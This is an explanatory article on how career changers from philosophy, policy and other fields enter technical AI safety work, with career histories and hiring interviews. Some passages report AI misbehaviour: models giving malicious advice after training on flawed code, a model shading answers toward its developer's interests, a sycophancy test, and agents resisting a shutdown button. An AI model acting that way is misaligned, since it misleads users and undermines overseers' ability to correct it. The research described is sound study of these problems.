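# Entering technical AI safety work from a non-technical background, and the evidence on who succeeds

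## What technical AI safety work consists of and how people enter it

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems safer by studying or changing how they behave. It developed around machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits. *AI safety technical research*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on socially useful work, estimates that the field had about 300 people worldwide in 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. Fellows aren't employees, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the field is clearly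 bigger and more crowded for newcomers today.

### An ordinary working day

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might train a small model further on a few thousand conversations in which the assistant admits what it doesn't know, then compare its answers with those of the original model. Researchers doing this kind of work spend much of the day getting the training run to work, reading outputs and finding out why a number looks odd. Others rarely work with models, and instead propose properties that a safe system ought to have and try to prove whether a given algorithm has them. 80,000 Hours describes this theoretical work as heavily mathematical and says that even the more conceptual approaches tend to rely on formal frameworks.

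Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers record those numbers, change some of them, and see how this affects the output. ARENA, a London bootcamp, teaches this by having participants replicate a well-known paper on how a small model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model answers "Mary". In outline, the researcher runs the model on a second sentence with the names changed, copies one component's internal values from that run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that component probably helps produce the answer. Repeating this for other components gives a rough map of how they produce the answer together.

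An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. People who build evaluations write questions or tasks, run models through them, read the transcripts and argue about whether a particular reply should count as a failure. In ARENA's week on evaluations, participants build a multiple-choice test and run it on current models with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute, then move on to systems that act through tools.

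Most technical AI safety work involves programming. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research contributors, who carry out experiments and need to be very good programmers, from research leads, who set direction and need less programming skill but more judgement about which questions are worth asking. According to its review, the vast majority of leads have a PhD, so the role with less programming, which might seem open to a philosopher or a lawyer, is mostly a senior one.

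### What people mean by "technical"

The word "technical" can refer to a degree in mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering. It can also refer to a skill, such as writing a working program or reading a regression table, however someone learned it. Very often people use it just to describe how they see themselves, and those who say "I'm not technical" have very different abilities.

A software engineer with a computer science degree has technical training, technical skills and a technical self-image. The distinction between these matters for people who have some but not others. A philosophy graduate may have taught herself Python and still call herself non-technical. A policy analyst may run statistical models every week under a job title that doesn't reflect it. A physics graduate who hasn't written code for fifteen years has a technical degree and self-image but would struggle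 with a coding test.

Organisations switch between these meanings, sometimes on a single web page. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI risk, describes its *Technical AI Safety* course as "for technical people" and aims it at researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers. Further down, the page says that participants need to know the basics of how developers train language models, and that BlueDot's own two-hour introductory course is enough preparation. A reader who doesn't consider herself technical may therefore leave at the headline, even though she could learn those basics in an afternoon. BlueDot evidently knows that such people exist, because it has also held an event, *Hackathon*, for those "worried by a lack of technical skills".

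MATS, a research fellowship, welcomes "technical researchers without prior ML experience", where "technical" seems to mean trained in some other quantitative field. ARENA's criteria are clearer and based on skill. It asks for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and says it is not looking for a single profile.

### One evaluation, worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model changes its answer when the user states an opinion. (People in the field call this tendency sycophancy. All the figures below are invented.)

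She first decides when a change in the model's answer would be a fault. A user's guess at the capital of Australia shouldn't change the answer at all. If a user reports seeing something that the model had no information about, some change is sensible. On a contested moral question, the right behaviour isn't obvious. She settles on factual questions with one correct answer, because any shift towards a wrong opinion there is plainly a fault. None of this requires writing code, and training in philosophy, law or psychology is good preparation for it.

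Then she writes 200 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. One is the bare question, and the other adds a line such as "I think it's B, but I'd like your view", where B is wrong. Many mistakes in writing the questions can spoil the test. If the wrong opinion is always B, a model that tends to choose B will look sycophantic. If the line hints that the user is an expert, the test measures deference to expertise instead. If the questions are so hard that the model is guessing, its answers will vary whatever the user says. People who have designed surveys, set exams or drafted contracts know this kind of problem well, and this step again requires no programming.

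The third step is to write a script that sends 400 prompts, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next, then stores the replies, extracts the chosen letter from each and compares the pairs. This requires programming skill, or help from a programmer or an AI coding agent (agents now write a good deal of such code). She also needs to read a sample of the replies herself to catch errors in the extraction. For example, a poorly written script will record B for the reply "B is a common mistake, the answer is C".

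The answer differs between the two versions for 46 of the 200 questions, or 23%. She then calculates the standard error using the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200), or about 0.03. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 29%. If she drew many new sets of 200 questions from the same pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

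That calculation needs only a pocket calculator. Knowing when the formula misleads is harder and takes some statistical training. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If she had produced her 200 questions by rewording 20 originals ten times each, and all ten versions of each original had given the same result, she would really have 20 observations, and the interval would stretch from roughly 5% to 41%.

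Last, she has to work out what the 23% means. Models often give different answers to the same question on two runs, so she should run the questions twice without the added line. If 16 answers change between those runs, that is 8%, and only about 15 of the 23 points look like an effect of the line. She should also count how many of the 46 changes went towards the user's opinion, and try adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any extra text changes the answers. Even with these checks, a result on quiz questions is weak evidence about long conversations on someone's health. Historians and social scientists routinely reason about rival causes in this way.

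Of the five steps, one strictly needs programming, one needs statistics, and the other three draw on training that many people outside computing already have. But there is no result without the code, and an opinion test on a finished model is about as accessible an example as the field offers. The interpretability exercise with Mary and John needs linear algebra and programming almost throughout.

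### Ways in

There are roughly four routes, and many people take more than one of them.

A course teaches a set syllabus. BlueDot's takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, with online discussions in groups of about eight. ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks for about 30 people, and it scheduled its ninth run to begin on October 5, 2026. Participants spend most of the early days programming in pairs through structured exercises, and they finish with a week-long project. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview.

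A fellowship is a funded period of research under a mentor. The main programme at MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks full time, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS now has seven tracks, including theory, policy and biosecurity, and applicants can expect a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Only the empirical track uses the standard coding assessment, which takes three to five hours. SPAR is a part-time programme that pairs people remotely with mentors for three months, usually at 5 to 20 hours a week. It requires no earlier research experience, though some of its projects call for specific skills. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished figures that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on.

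A self-directed project is a piece of research or engineering that a person chooses to do without being assigned it. The opinion test above would qualify. For people who want some structure, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* involves 25 hours of work, a weekly hour with an expert and a few peers, and a published write-up at the end. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and BlueDot counts teachers and policymakers among its most impactful participants. BlueDot expects participants to be comfortable with coding. Those who aren't can do a written project instead, such as a blog post, though that is hardly technical work.

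Direct hire means getting a job without any of these. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they wanted a strong track record, either from years of professional experience or from "a few impressive projects". The second option is more relevant to career changers, since anyone with the time can do projects. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* draws on three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. These cover all of AI safety and security, so the total doesn't show the number of research vacancies.

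Employers seem to respect the taught routes. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations answered questions about hiring. When they named programmes for building skills, BlueDot's courses came first, the Talos Fellowship second and MATS third. Talos prepares people for policy work, so the leaders were not thinking only of technical jobs. Their recommendations also don't show that a programme changes anyone's prospects.

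### Whom 80,000 Hours calls a good fit

The 80,000 Hours career review briefly lists who might suit different roles. A strong software engineer could apply for contributor roles in empirical research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. Someone who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD is on track to become a research lead. Someone very strong in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical alignment research.

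Benjamin Hilton wrote the review containing this advice when he was an analyst at 80,000 Hours. A recording of him reading it aloud is dated December 12, 2023 (Hilton, 2023, *Career review*), and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* shows an update in August 2024. Both the original and the listed update came before AI coding agents were in wide use. The revisions changed the names of organisations, among other things, but not the main requirement. An early forum copy of 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* and the current version both contain the sentence "You'll need a quantitative background and should probably enjoy programming".

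The list describes strong candidates well, but each line gives a sufficient condition for probably doing well, which readers can easily mistake for a necessary one. A lawyer who fits none of the three profiles may stop reading, although the profiles don't imply that she would do badly.

Careless reading does not explain all of that, because the review also states a necessary condition, a strong quantitative background, though not necessarily in computing. It softens this in places, saying that people who have never programmed may be a good fit if they can break problems into logical parts and test hypotheses. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group, also told 80,000 Hours that it was open to people with no research background. Three technical researchers reviewed the text, but it rests on the judgement of people inside the field, in what 80,000 Hours calls a "medium-depth investigation",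 and it does not compare how people with and without a quantitative background got on. There is also no count of readers whom the list put off, and the claim that it could put readers off is inferred from how people read lists.

Such judgement can miss the effect of self-selection. People decide for themselves whether to apply, and their choices shape the pool before an employer judges anyone. If lawyers don't apply, an employer who treats every application fairly will still hire mostly engineers. Career advice will then accurately describe successful applicants as engineers, which may discourage other lawyers from applying.

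Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from those who succeeded, without seeing those who tried and failed. It can make success look more likely than it is. BlueDot's course pages open with a long list of places where alumni now work, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but by its own count it has trained more than 10,000 people, of whom hundreds now work in the field. Similarly, suppose ten philosophers publish accounts of how they became alignment researchers. Those accounts are very encouraging if twenty people tried and close to a warning if two thousand did, but readers can't tell from the accounts how many tried.

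## Individual histories of people who moved from philosophy, policy and other fields

Amanda Askell is probably the best-known person to have moved from philosophy into technical alignment work. She studied philosophy and fine art at the University of Dundee, took a graduate philosophy degree at Oxford and received her doctorate from New York University in 2018. That November she joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team, according to the encyclopedia article *Amanda Askell*. She now leads the personality alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lawfare credits her as the main author of Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words on the values Claude should have.

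Askell described her move in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from an episode that also featured her. She first thought about the political effects of AI, then drifted into evaluation, including tests of whether people can tell AI output from human output. When she joined Anthropic in 2021, she took up technical alignment work to see if she could do it. She names no course or teacher, and thinks she learns this kind of work well from projects, even silly ones, but not from courses and books. For example, when she got slightly addicted to a word game, she would write a program to solve it. She learned to code well enough to enjoy it, though she says "I'm not an amazing engineer".

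Askell did have formal training of another kind. Her personal page, *About Me*, lists ethics, decision theory and formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study belief and evidence. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, which involves no programming but is close to mathematics. If two worlds each contain infinitely many happy people, and everyone in the first is twice as happy as in the second, the total happiness is infinite in both, so the totals can't be used to rank them. Philosophers instead propose axioms and work out what follows from them. One such axiom is that if the same people exist in two worlds and all of them are better off in one, that world is better. Askell argued that some plausible axioms together cause problems for a wide range of ethical theories.

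She had a salary from an AI company within months of her doctorate, and did most of her technical learning afterwards, among very good engineers. Someone hoping to copy her by learning at home in the evenings has neither advantage. She also joined OpenAI when far fewer people wanted to work there.

### Quantitative training behind a philosophy degree

Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, also has a philosophy doctorate, from MIT. Calling him a "philosopher turned AI researcher" is accurate but quite misleading, because he did technical work alongside philosophy. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists a first degree in philosophy and mathematics from Columbia and two doctoral supervisors, Roger White in the philosophy of science and Vikash Mansinghka in machine learning. He started the doctorate in 2008, and by 2009 he had co-authored a paper at NeurIPS,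 a leading machine learning conference, on inferring whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. In 2010 he taught an introduction to political philosophy and was first author of a paper on learning people's preferences.

He got his first paid research job in 2013, five years into his doctorate, at MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, hired him in 2015. So he spent about seven years around machine learning researchers, and published with some of them, before he took a job working on AI safety.

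His current research is still somewhat philosophical. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he describes training a model on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant gives users code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model behaved badly on unrelated subjects, sometimes giving malicious advice or praising the Nazis. The effect disappeared when his team used secure code instead, and mostly disappeared when the code was flawed but the user had asked for it that way for a computer security class. So the flawed code can't be the whole cause, and it seems to matter that the assistant is deceiving someone. Running the second comparison takes machine learning skills, though a philosopher might well think of it.

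Another of his team's experiments doesn't require training a model. The researchers ask a model how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst, then ask again after the user mentions thinking of investing in Anthropic. Claude models tend to give a lower probability the second time, but not when the user mentions Google or OpenAI instead. The experiment is very similar to the opinion test in the previous section, and someone from a non-technical background could plausibly have designed it.

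Elliott Thornley started in a field that looks further from computing, though it includes formal proofs. His Oxford thesis topic was population axiology, the study of how to rank populations that differ in size and in how well people live, according to OOC DTP, a doctoral training partnership for the arts and humanities. One of his papers, dated 2021 in the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*, has a title beginning "The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology". Results like this prove that no ranking can meet all of a set of attractive conditions.

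Thornley brought the same skill to AI. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In principle, such an agent has no preference between being shut down early and running on, so it has no reason to give anything up to keep running.

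Up to this point Thornley had needed proofs but no code. His forum profile, *EJT*, dates the theorems to October 2023 and the first training experiment to July 2024. In that experiment, he and his collaborators trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a later paper on testing models for resistance to shutdown, lists his co-authors as Alexander Roman, Christos Ziakas, Leyton Ho and Louis Thomson. Ziakas also publishes on automated attacks that find weaknesses in language models. Thornley's history is therefore good evidence that a philosopher can start and lead a training experiment with four collaborators, and weaker evidence that one could do it alone.

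Elliott Thornley's first paid role in the field was a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the year after his doctorate ended. He then held postdoctoral posts at Oxford and MIT. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* records that he calls his project at MIT "constructive decision theory". By July 2026 he was writing about changes to the standard methods for training language models on people's preferences, according to the posts listed on his profile on another forum, *Elliott Thornley*.

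A less famous example is Thomas Bush, who took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at the London School of Economics. In *Thomas Bush*, he then lists a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, a research assistantship in David Krueger's AI safety lab, a MATS fellowship under Adrià Garriga-Alonso and a place on a doctoral programme at Oxford. The master's made up for his non-technical background, and his supervisors after that were established researchers. Studying economics probably helped too, since it usually includes some calculus and statistics.

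None of these four trained in law, and only Askell came through a policy job, an unusual one as a research scientist at an AI company. Her example offers some encouragement to a legislative aide or solicitor who wants to do interpretability research, but her background was not much like theirs.

### Two fellowships for people from other disciplines

Thornley's fellowship was part of the most direct attempt to bring philosophers into AI safety as a group. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months (CAIS, *AISN #28*). The programme was for doctoral students, postdocs and professors of philosophy, so nobody joined straight from a first degree (CAIS, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,433,000 for it. Some of that money went to a workshop and competition prizes, so the grant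 provided at most about $119,000 per fellow.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran its philosophy fellowship to have philosophers find and clarify unclear ideas in AI safety and so guide technical research, not to turn them into engineers. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports eighteen original papers, on subjects such as interpretability and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). The fellows also produced a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* and ran workshops, including one that had $50,000 of outside funding to connect technical and conceptual researchers. Guest speakers included moral philosophers such as Shelly Kagan and machine learning researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt.

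Judging by their titles, the fellows' listed outputs from 2023 are arguments, surveys and newspaper articles, and none appears to report a training experiment. Thornley's training experiment came the following year. He seems to be the exception, so the fellowship is not a proven way into programming.

William D'Alessandro, another fellow, has published more typical work. *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (D'Alessandro, 2023) asks whether an AI system that follows moral rules would be safe, which is a philosopher's question. He later took a post at Oxford and published on whether language models could help people make biological weapons. He too has training outside philosophy, as the University of Oxford lists a master's degree in mathematics that he finished in 2019, two years after his philosophy doctorate.

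PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits more widely, pairing people who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors in AI alignment. It says participants usually have a doctorate or more. In 2024 its fellows spent three months in a shared London office, working on twelve projects. One fellow, an assistant professor in Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how models learn. Others studied the geometry of language-model learning, the foundations of causality and whether language models could be conscious.

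Matthew A. Clarke moved from biomedical research into interpretability, where he worked on sparse autoencoders. These are tools that break a model's internal numbers into many "features", each ideally matching a recognisable concept. Clarke found that features don't switch on independently, and that some pairs occur together very often. PIBBSS credits his scientific background with bringing rigour to the problem, which seems fair, since he had probably spent years analysing messy measurements before the move.

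Shaun Raviv, the fellow whose profession was furthest from mathematics, used the three months to learn about the field so that he could report on it as a journalist. That is a good result, but it isn't a move into technical research.

Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their projects at 7 out of 10 or higher. One described an interpretability result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). Another fellow, Agustin Martinez Suñé, was informally offered a postdoctoral post at a leading university. PIBBSS thinks several of these career changes are unlikely to have happened without the fellowship. It may be right, but it did not compare fellows with similar people it turned down, and the mentors were rating projects they had helped to shape. PIBBSS also listed more technical support for experiments as a needed improvement, so even people with doctorates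 in quantitative subjects seem to have wanted help.

### Attempts that ended elsewhere

In about 2022 an Oxford philosophy graduate with a first-class degree and five years' experience as a programmer asked an online forum how to get into AI safety research. The graduate was in their late twenties and ready to relocate or retrain. They had used Python full time for about a year, finished Andrew Ng's online machine learning course and learned some basic statistics. 80,000 Hours had advised them and encouraged them to look at this path.

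The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp and a local master's programme in computer science had already rejected the graduate. The graduate had considered the bootcamp a long shot and blamed that rejection on the timed algorithm problems in its selection test. The master's programme cited insufficient training. The graduate still had to learn multivariable calculus and backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a neural network. They suspected that the research was closer to philosophy in its method, with mathematics as a prerequisite.

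The replies were kind but not very expert. One person recommended coaching. Another described six kinds of AI safety career but admitted to having no idea what they were talking about when it came to whether to get a doctorate. The public thread doesn't record what happened next, so the poster shouldn't be counted as a failure. It does show that someone with a philosophy degree and more programming experience than Askell seems to have had in 2018 could still be turned away twice.

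Avital, who tells the story in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, gave up on the technical route for a different reason. A writer and researcher who liked talking to people, Avital first read about AI safety and assumed that the field needed only money and technical talent, then went to graduate school in medieval history. Avital knew that technical skills would improve the odds, but concluded that "it wasn't how my brain worked". After meeting more people in the field, Avital found that writing and research were also useful there.

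It isn't clear from the article how hard Avital tried to learn, or for how long. The same sentence could describe someone who struggled through six months of programming or someone who disliked a first tutorial, and the first person would have learned much more about their own abilities.

### Whether the switch is worth attempting

Avital argues that many people shouldn't regard non-technical work as second best. AI safety organisations have to hire people, run events, raise money and explain their research. Some of Avital's acquaintances have left technical roles because they thought they were needed more in communications or operations.

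The organisers of a 2026 residency for generalists (people who can run programmes and organisations) counted about 20 fellowships for researchers, with more than 2,000 places, and roughly seven for everyone else, with about 300. In their experience, research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but between zero and five qualified people. They also believed that each extra researcher was adding less than before, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI might automate research before it automates managing people.

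The organisers were advertising a programme, and their evidence came from their own hiring and from conversations with about 30 leaders of organisations. They claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but not that they do more good. If hundreds apply and almost none qualify, the work can hardly be an easy alternative for people who dislike mathematics. The organisers wanted people who already understood the field well, so a historian or a lawyer would have to learn it first.

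In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) makes the opposite case. ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.) People can't know whether they would be very good at something until they try it, tlevin argues, so they should start with whatever would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it. tlevin thought that was technical AI safety research, which had only 100 to 200 full-time people. Most people early in their careers should therefore try it for a few months, and anyone who found it miserable could stop.

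Much of the post is about why people don't try technical work. Someone meets researchers who seem much cleverer, decides that policy or philosophy must be the better fit, and builds an identity around that decision. Sometimes, tlevin wrote, the researchers just know vocabulary that a newcomer could learn in a couple of weeks. But tlevin thought that people who had studied reasonably hard for the math section of the SAT, the US college entrance test, and still scored below 700 should probably not try. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that some people who scored lower might do useful work.

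In a footnote, tlevin guessed that delaying a policy career by a year, for example to do a trial, reduces a person's lifetime impact by 10% to 20%. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought this was too high. He assumed a 5% chance each year that AI makes all later work irrelevant, and that productivity grows by 30% a year until it peaks at 100 times its starting level. Under those assumptions, a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%.

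By simple proportion, a three-month trial would then use up about 1.7% of the value of a person's alternative career. If 2% of the people who try turn out to be well suited (an invented figure), the trial is worthwhile on average only if those people's technical work would be about 1.8 times as valuable as their alternative. If 10% are well suited, 1.2 times would be enough. Most of the disagreement is about how many people are suited and how much more valuable their technical work would be, and the individual histories don't help estimate either.

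In May 2023 tlevin added a note withdrawing the conclusion and recommending that most people early in their careers work on AI governance instead, unless they have exceptional talent for alignment research or fit something else very well. Policy work now seemed more tractable to tlevin than it had before, and alignment research less so. An earlier correction had already acknowledged that a few months of studying machine learning could set back someone aiming for a policy career.

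The withdrawal affects only the third step, and tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning behind the first two, including the advice to rule out the most important work only for good reasons. The third step has probably weakened further since then, because the field now trains thousands of research fellows a year and is no longer neglected in the way tlevin described. The case for a technical switch is now fairly weak for a lawyer with real prospects in government. It still seems reasonable for a philosophy graduate who likes puzzles and has no such prospects to spend a few months finding out whether technical work suits them.

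### Twenty successes and 980 other people

Askell advises newcomers to find a project and see if they can carry it out. Success stories alone can't show whether this advice works. If 1,000 people from non-technical backgrounds tried to enter the field, and all 20 who succeeded had followed the advice, the other 980 might have followed it too.

Now suppose that 882 of the other 980 people, or 90%, also did projects. Then 20 of the 902 people who did projects succeeded, a rate of 2.2%. None of the 98 who did no projects succeeded, but at the overall success rate of 2%, we would expect only about two of them to. Even if projects made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all 20 people who succeeded had done them.

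Alternatively, suppose that only 98 of the 980 did projects. Then 20 of the 118 people who did projects succeeded, or 17%, while none of the other 882 did. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Doing projects would then be a very good sign, though perhaps only because determined people are more likely to do them. The 20 successful people could tell the same stories in both cases, because the cases differ only in what the other 980 did.

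The same problem affects the mathematics and formal logic in the backgrounds of Askell, Evans and Thornley. That background may have been essential to them, but it may also be common among people who tried and failed, as the Oxford graduate's programming experience suggests. The graduate was in the same position as the 980 when writing to the forum, and that attempt is public only because the graduate asked strangers for advice.

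## Interviews with career changers and employers about barriers

People who are still trying to get into AI safety rarely publish their histories, so learning about their experiences requires interviews. In 2026, two career changers, one from operations and one from technology consulting and teaching, conducted two rounds of these interviews and published them on an online forum. Both were trying to enter the field themselves, and they acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem with how people enter it.

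For the first round, they wrote to about 20 organisations and twelve replied. By the time they published, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. The contributors were senior staff who ran operations, finance or hiring, mostly at organisations that work on AI governance or on bringing people into the field. They hired for operations and management rather than research. Four said they found people through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it.

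The employers disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to the mission first, because a new colleague can learn about the field later. Others put professional skill first and thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries had already shown commitment. One employer may therefore want a candidate whom another would reject.

The second round had 25 new interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals making substantial efforts to enter the field, and seven were with organisation leaders and people who recruit or match candidates. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, policy, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people called this the most complicated career change they had ever made.

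Most of the professionals found the interviewers through the first article, which argued that the route into the field was unreliable, so people who had found it easy had less reason to get in touch. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had already found work from those who were still looking. The counts below are therefore a good guide to the kinds of barrier people meet, but not to how common each one is.

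| Barrier | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Employers screen for familiarity with the AI safety community | 5 interviewees on the hiring side |
| Candidates don't know which signals matter | 9 candidates |
| Rejected candidates get little or no useful feedback | 7 interviewees |
| Employers are very cautious about whom they hire | 7 candidates |
| Interviewers are still learning to judge the role | 8 accounts |
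| One advertisement combines several different jobs | 5 interviewees from other fields |
| Job descriptions use terms that other industries don't | 4 interviewees |
| Organisations struggle to read outside credentials | 3 organisations |

These figures are minimums because the interviewers adapted their questions to each person. The nine candidates who didn't mention being confused about signals may still have been.

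In the worst single case, a senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests (sample tasks) totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a trial period of real work. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted earlier.

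Most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on activities such as applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Three had received a career transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven no longer felt able to keep going.

### How an employer can misread a policy career

The interviewers saw what they call "signal mismatch" as a central problem. People in AI safety and people in other professions use different evidence to judge whether someone is good, and each side has trouble interpreting the other's.

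A hypothetical civil servant has worked in a transport ministry for twelve years. She has taken two sets of safety rules through public consultation, negotiated with manufacturers who opposed them, and briefed ministers from rival parties. Anyone in government can see from this that she writes clearly for non-experts, copes with hostile meetings and gets rules into force. She applies for a policy job at an AI safety organisation.

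The employer wants those skills, but also wants to know whether she understands the risks from advanced AI and cares about reducing them. Her record doesn't show either, so the employer looks for substitutes, such as a well-known course, attendance at certain events, or familiarity with the field's vocabulary. She has none of these, which could mean that she doesn't care, or only that she has never met anyone who works on AI safety. After their first round of interviews, the interviewers suspected that hiring managers often mistake this lack of contact for a lack of concern.

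Her strengths may not help her, because an employer who has never worked in government can't easily tell how hard it is to get a rule through consultation. Some employers may even count the experience against her. In a comment on the interviews, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The commenter objected that people in public health constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

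Then the civil servant gets a rejection without explanation. She can't tell whether she lacks a skill, described it badly or applied at a bad time, so she doesn't know what to change. One of the real candidates dealt with this by describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* describes a highly skilled professional, new to AI safety, who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy rejected the applicant in the first round, for reasons the applicant couldn't see. The article attributes such rejections to a lack of "context", meaning knowledge of the field and its people, which candidates from outside may not realise they are missing.

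This hurts employers too. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that policy experience was among the things that leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey found hardest to hire for, although one to three years of it seemed to be plenty. Several of those leaders also thought that, except for technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented or moderately experienced person enough background in AI. If they are right, the civil servant is about one course away from a job that employers say they can't fill. For roles outside technical research, contributors to the first round of interviews thought a senior professional could pick up the background in weeks, but a commenter who had run a regional AI safety group was sceptical unless the newcomer had a great deal of individual mentoring.

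### Advice to build something

Candidates who ask how to prove themselves are often told to build something or write in public. One of the 18 professionals, with a decade of experience in product work, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count or who would be impressed by it. They suspected that anyone self-directed enough to build things alone wouldn't be looking for a job.

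As Barnes explains, employers need to know that a person can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable, and public work is a good way to show this. So the advice is sensible, but it doesn't include guidance on what a lawyer should build.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of following such advice. Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, led the redesign of an events page for one AI safety organisation and rebuilt another's whole site, both without pay. She also took a short BlueDot course and went to a large conference, where people told her again that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no paid work. She doubted that writing publicly was a good use of most people's time, and Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. He thought people should be advised to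 "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for".

West also explained why employers find it hard to be more exact. He wanted only highly skilled people to apply, but putting "senior" in the title would discourage talented young people. Ideally, he would invite anyone who can do a certain thing to apply, but that criterion is often hard to make objective, and when it's subjective, only confident people apply. Requiring that applicants have already done it is easier to check, but limits the pool to people who have held a very similar job, which excludes almost every career changer. If he instead asked people he trusts for names, he would never hire anyone from outside his circle.

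### Why employers are cautious

One organisation in the second round received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Reported reading times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per application, so reading all 670 would take between five and a half and almost 56 hours.

Many of those applications may be quite good. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance. This seems to conflict with the residency organisers' report, in the previous section, of between zero and five qualified people for non-research vacancies. Both can be true if many candidates look qualified but few are, and there is some evidence for this. At one organisation, people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough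 and using independent judgement. Employers could therefore reasonably trust résumés less and test more people with unusual ones.

AI has made the written part of an application even less informative. Recruiters in the second round described résumés that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed when asked about it on a call. Contributors to the first round had noticed that applying now takes so little effort that a large number of applications is no longer evidence of real interest, nor is a well-written answer evidence of clear thinking. The wider technology industry has the same problem. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026), which draws on more than 50 of the industry's hiring managers and job seekers, describes recruiters who have given up on unsolicited applications because so many are AI-written,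 some of them from bogus candidates.

Career changers probably suffer most from this. An engineer's résumé more or less explains itself, but a historian who applies for a job in AI safety needs a paragraph to say why the application makes sense, and employers have stopped trusting paragraphs. (Some employers have picked up the habit themselves, and a few candidates met interviewers who relied heavily on AI-generated questions.)

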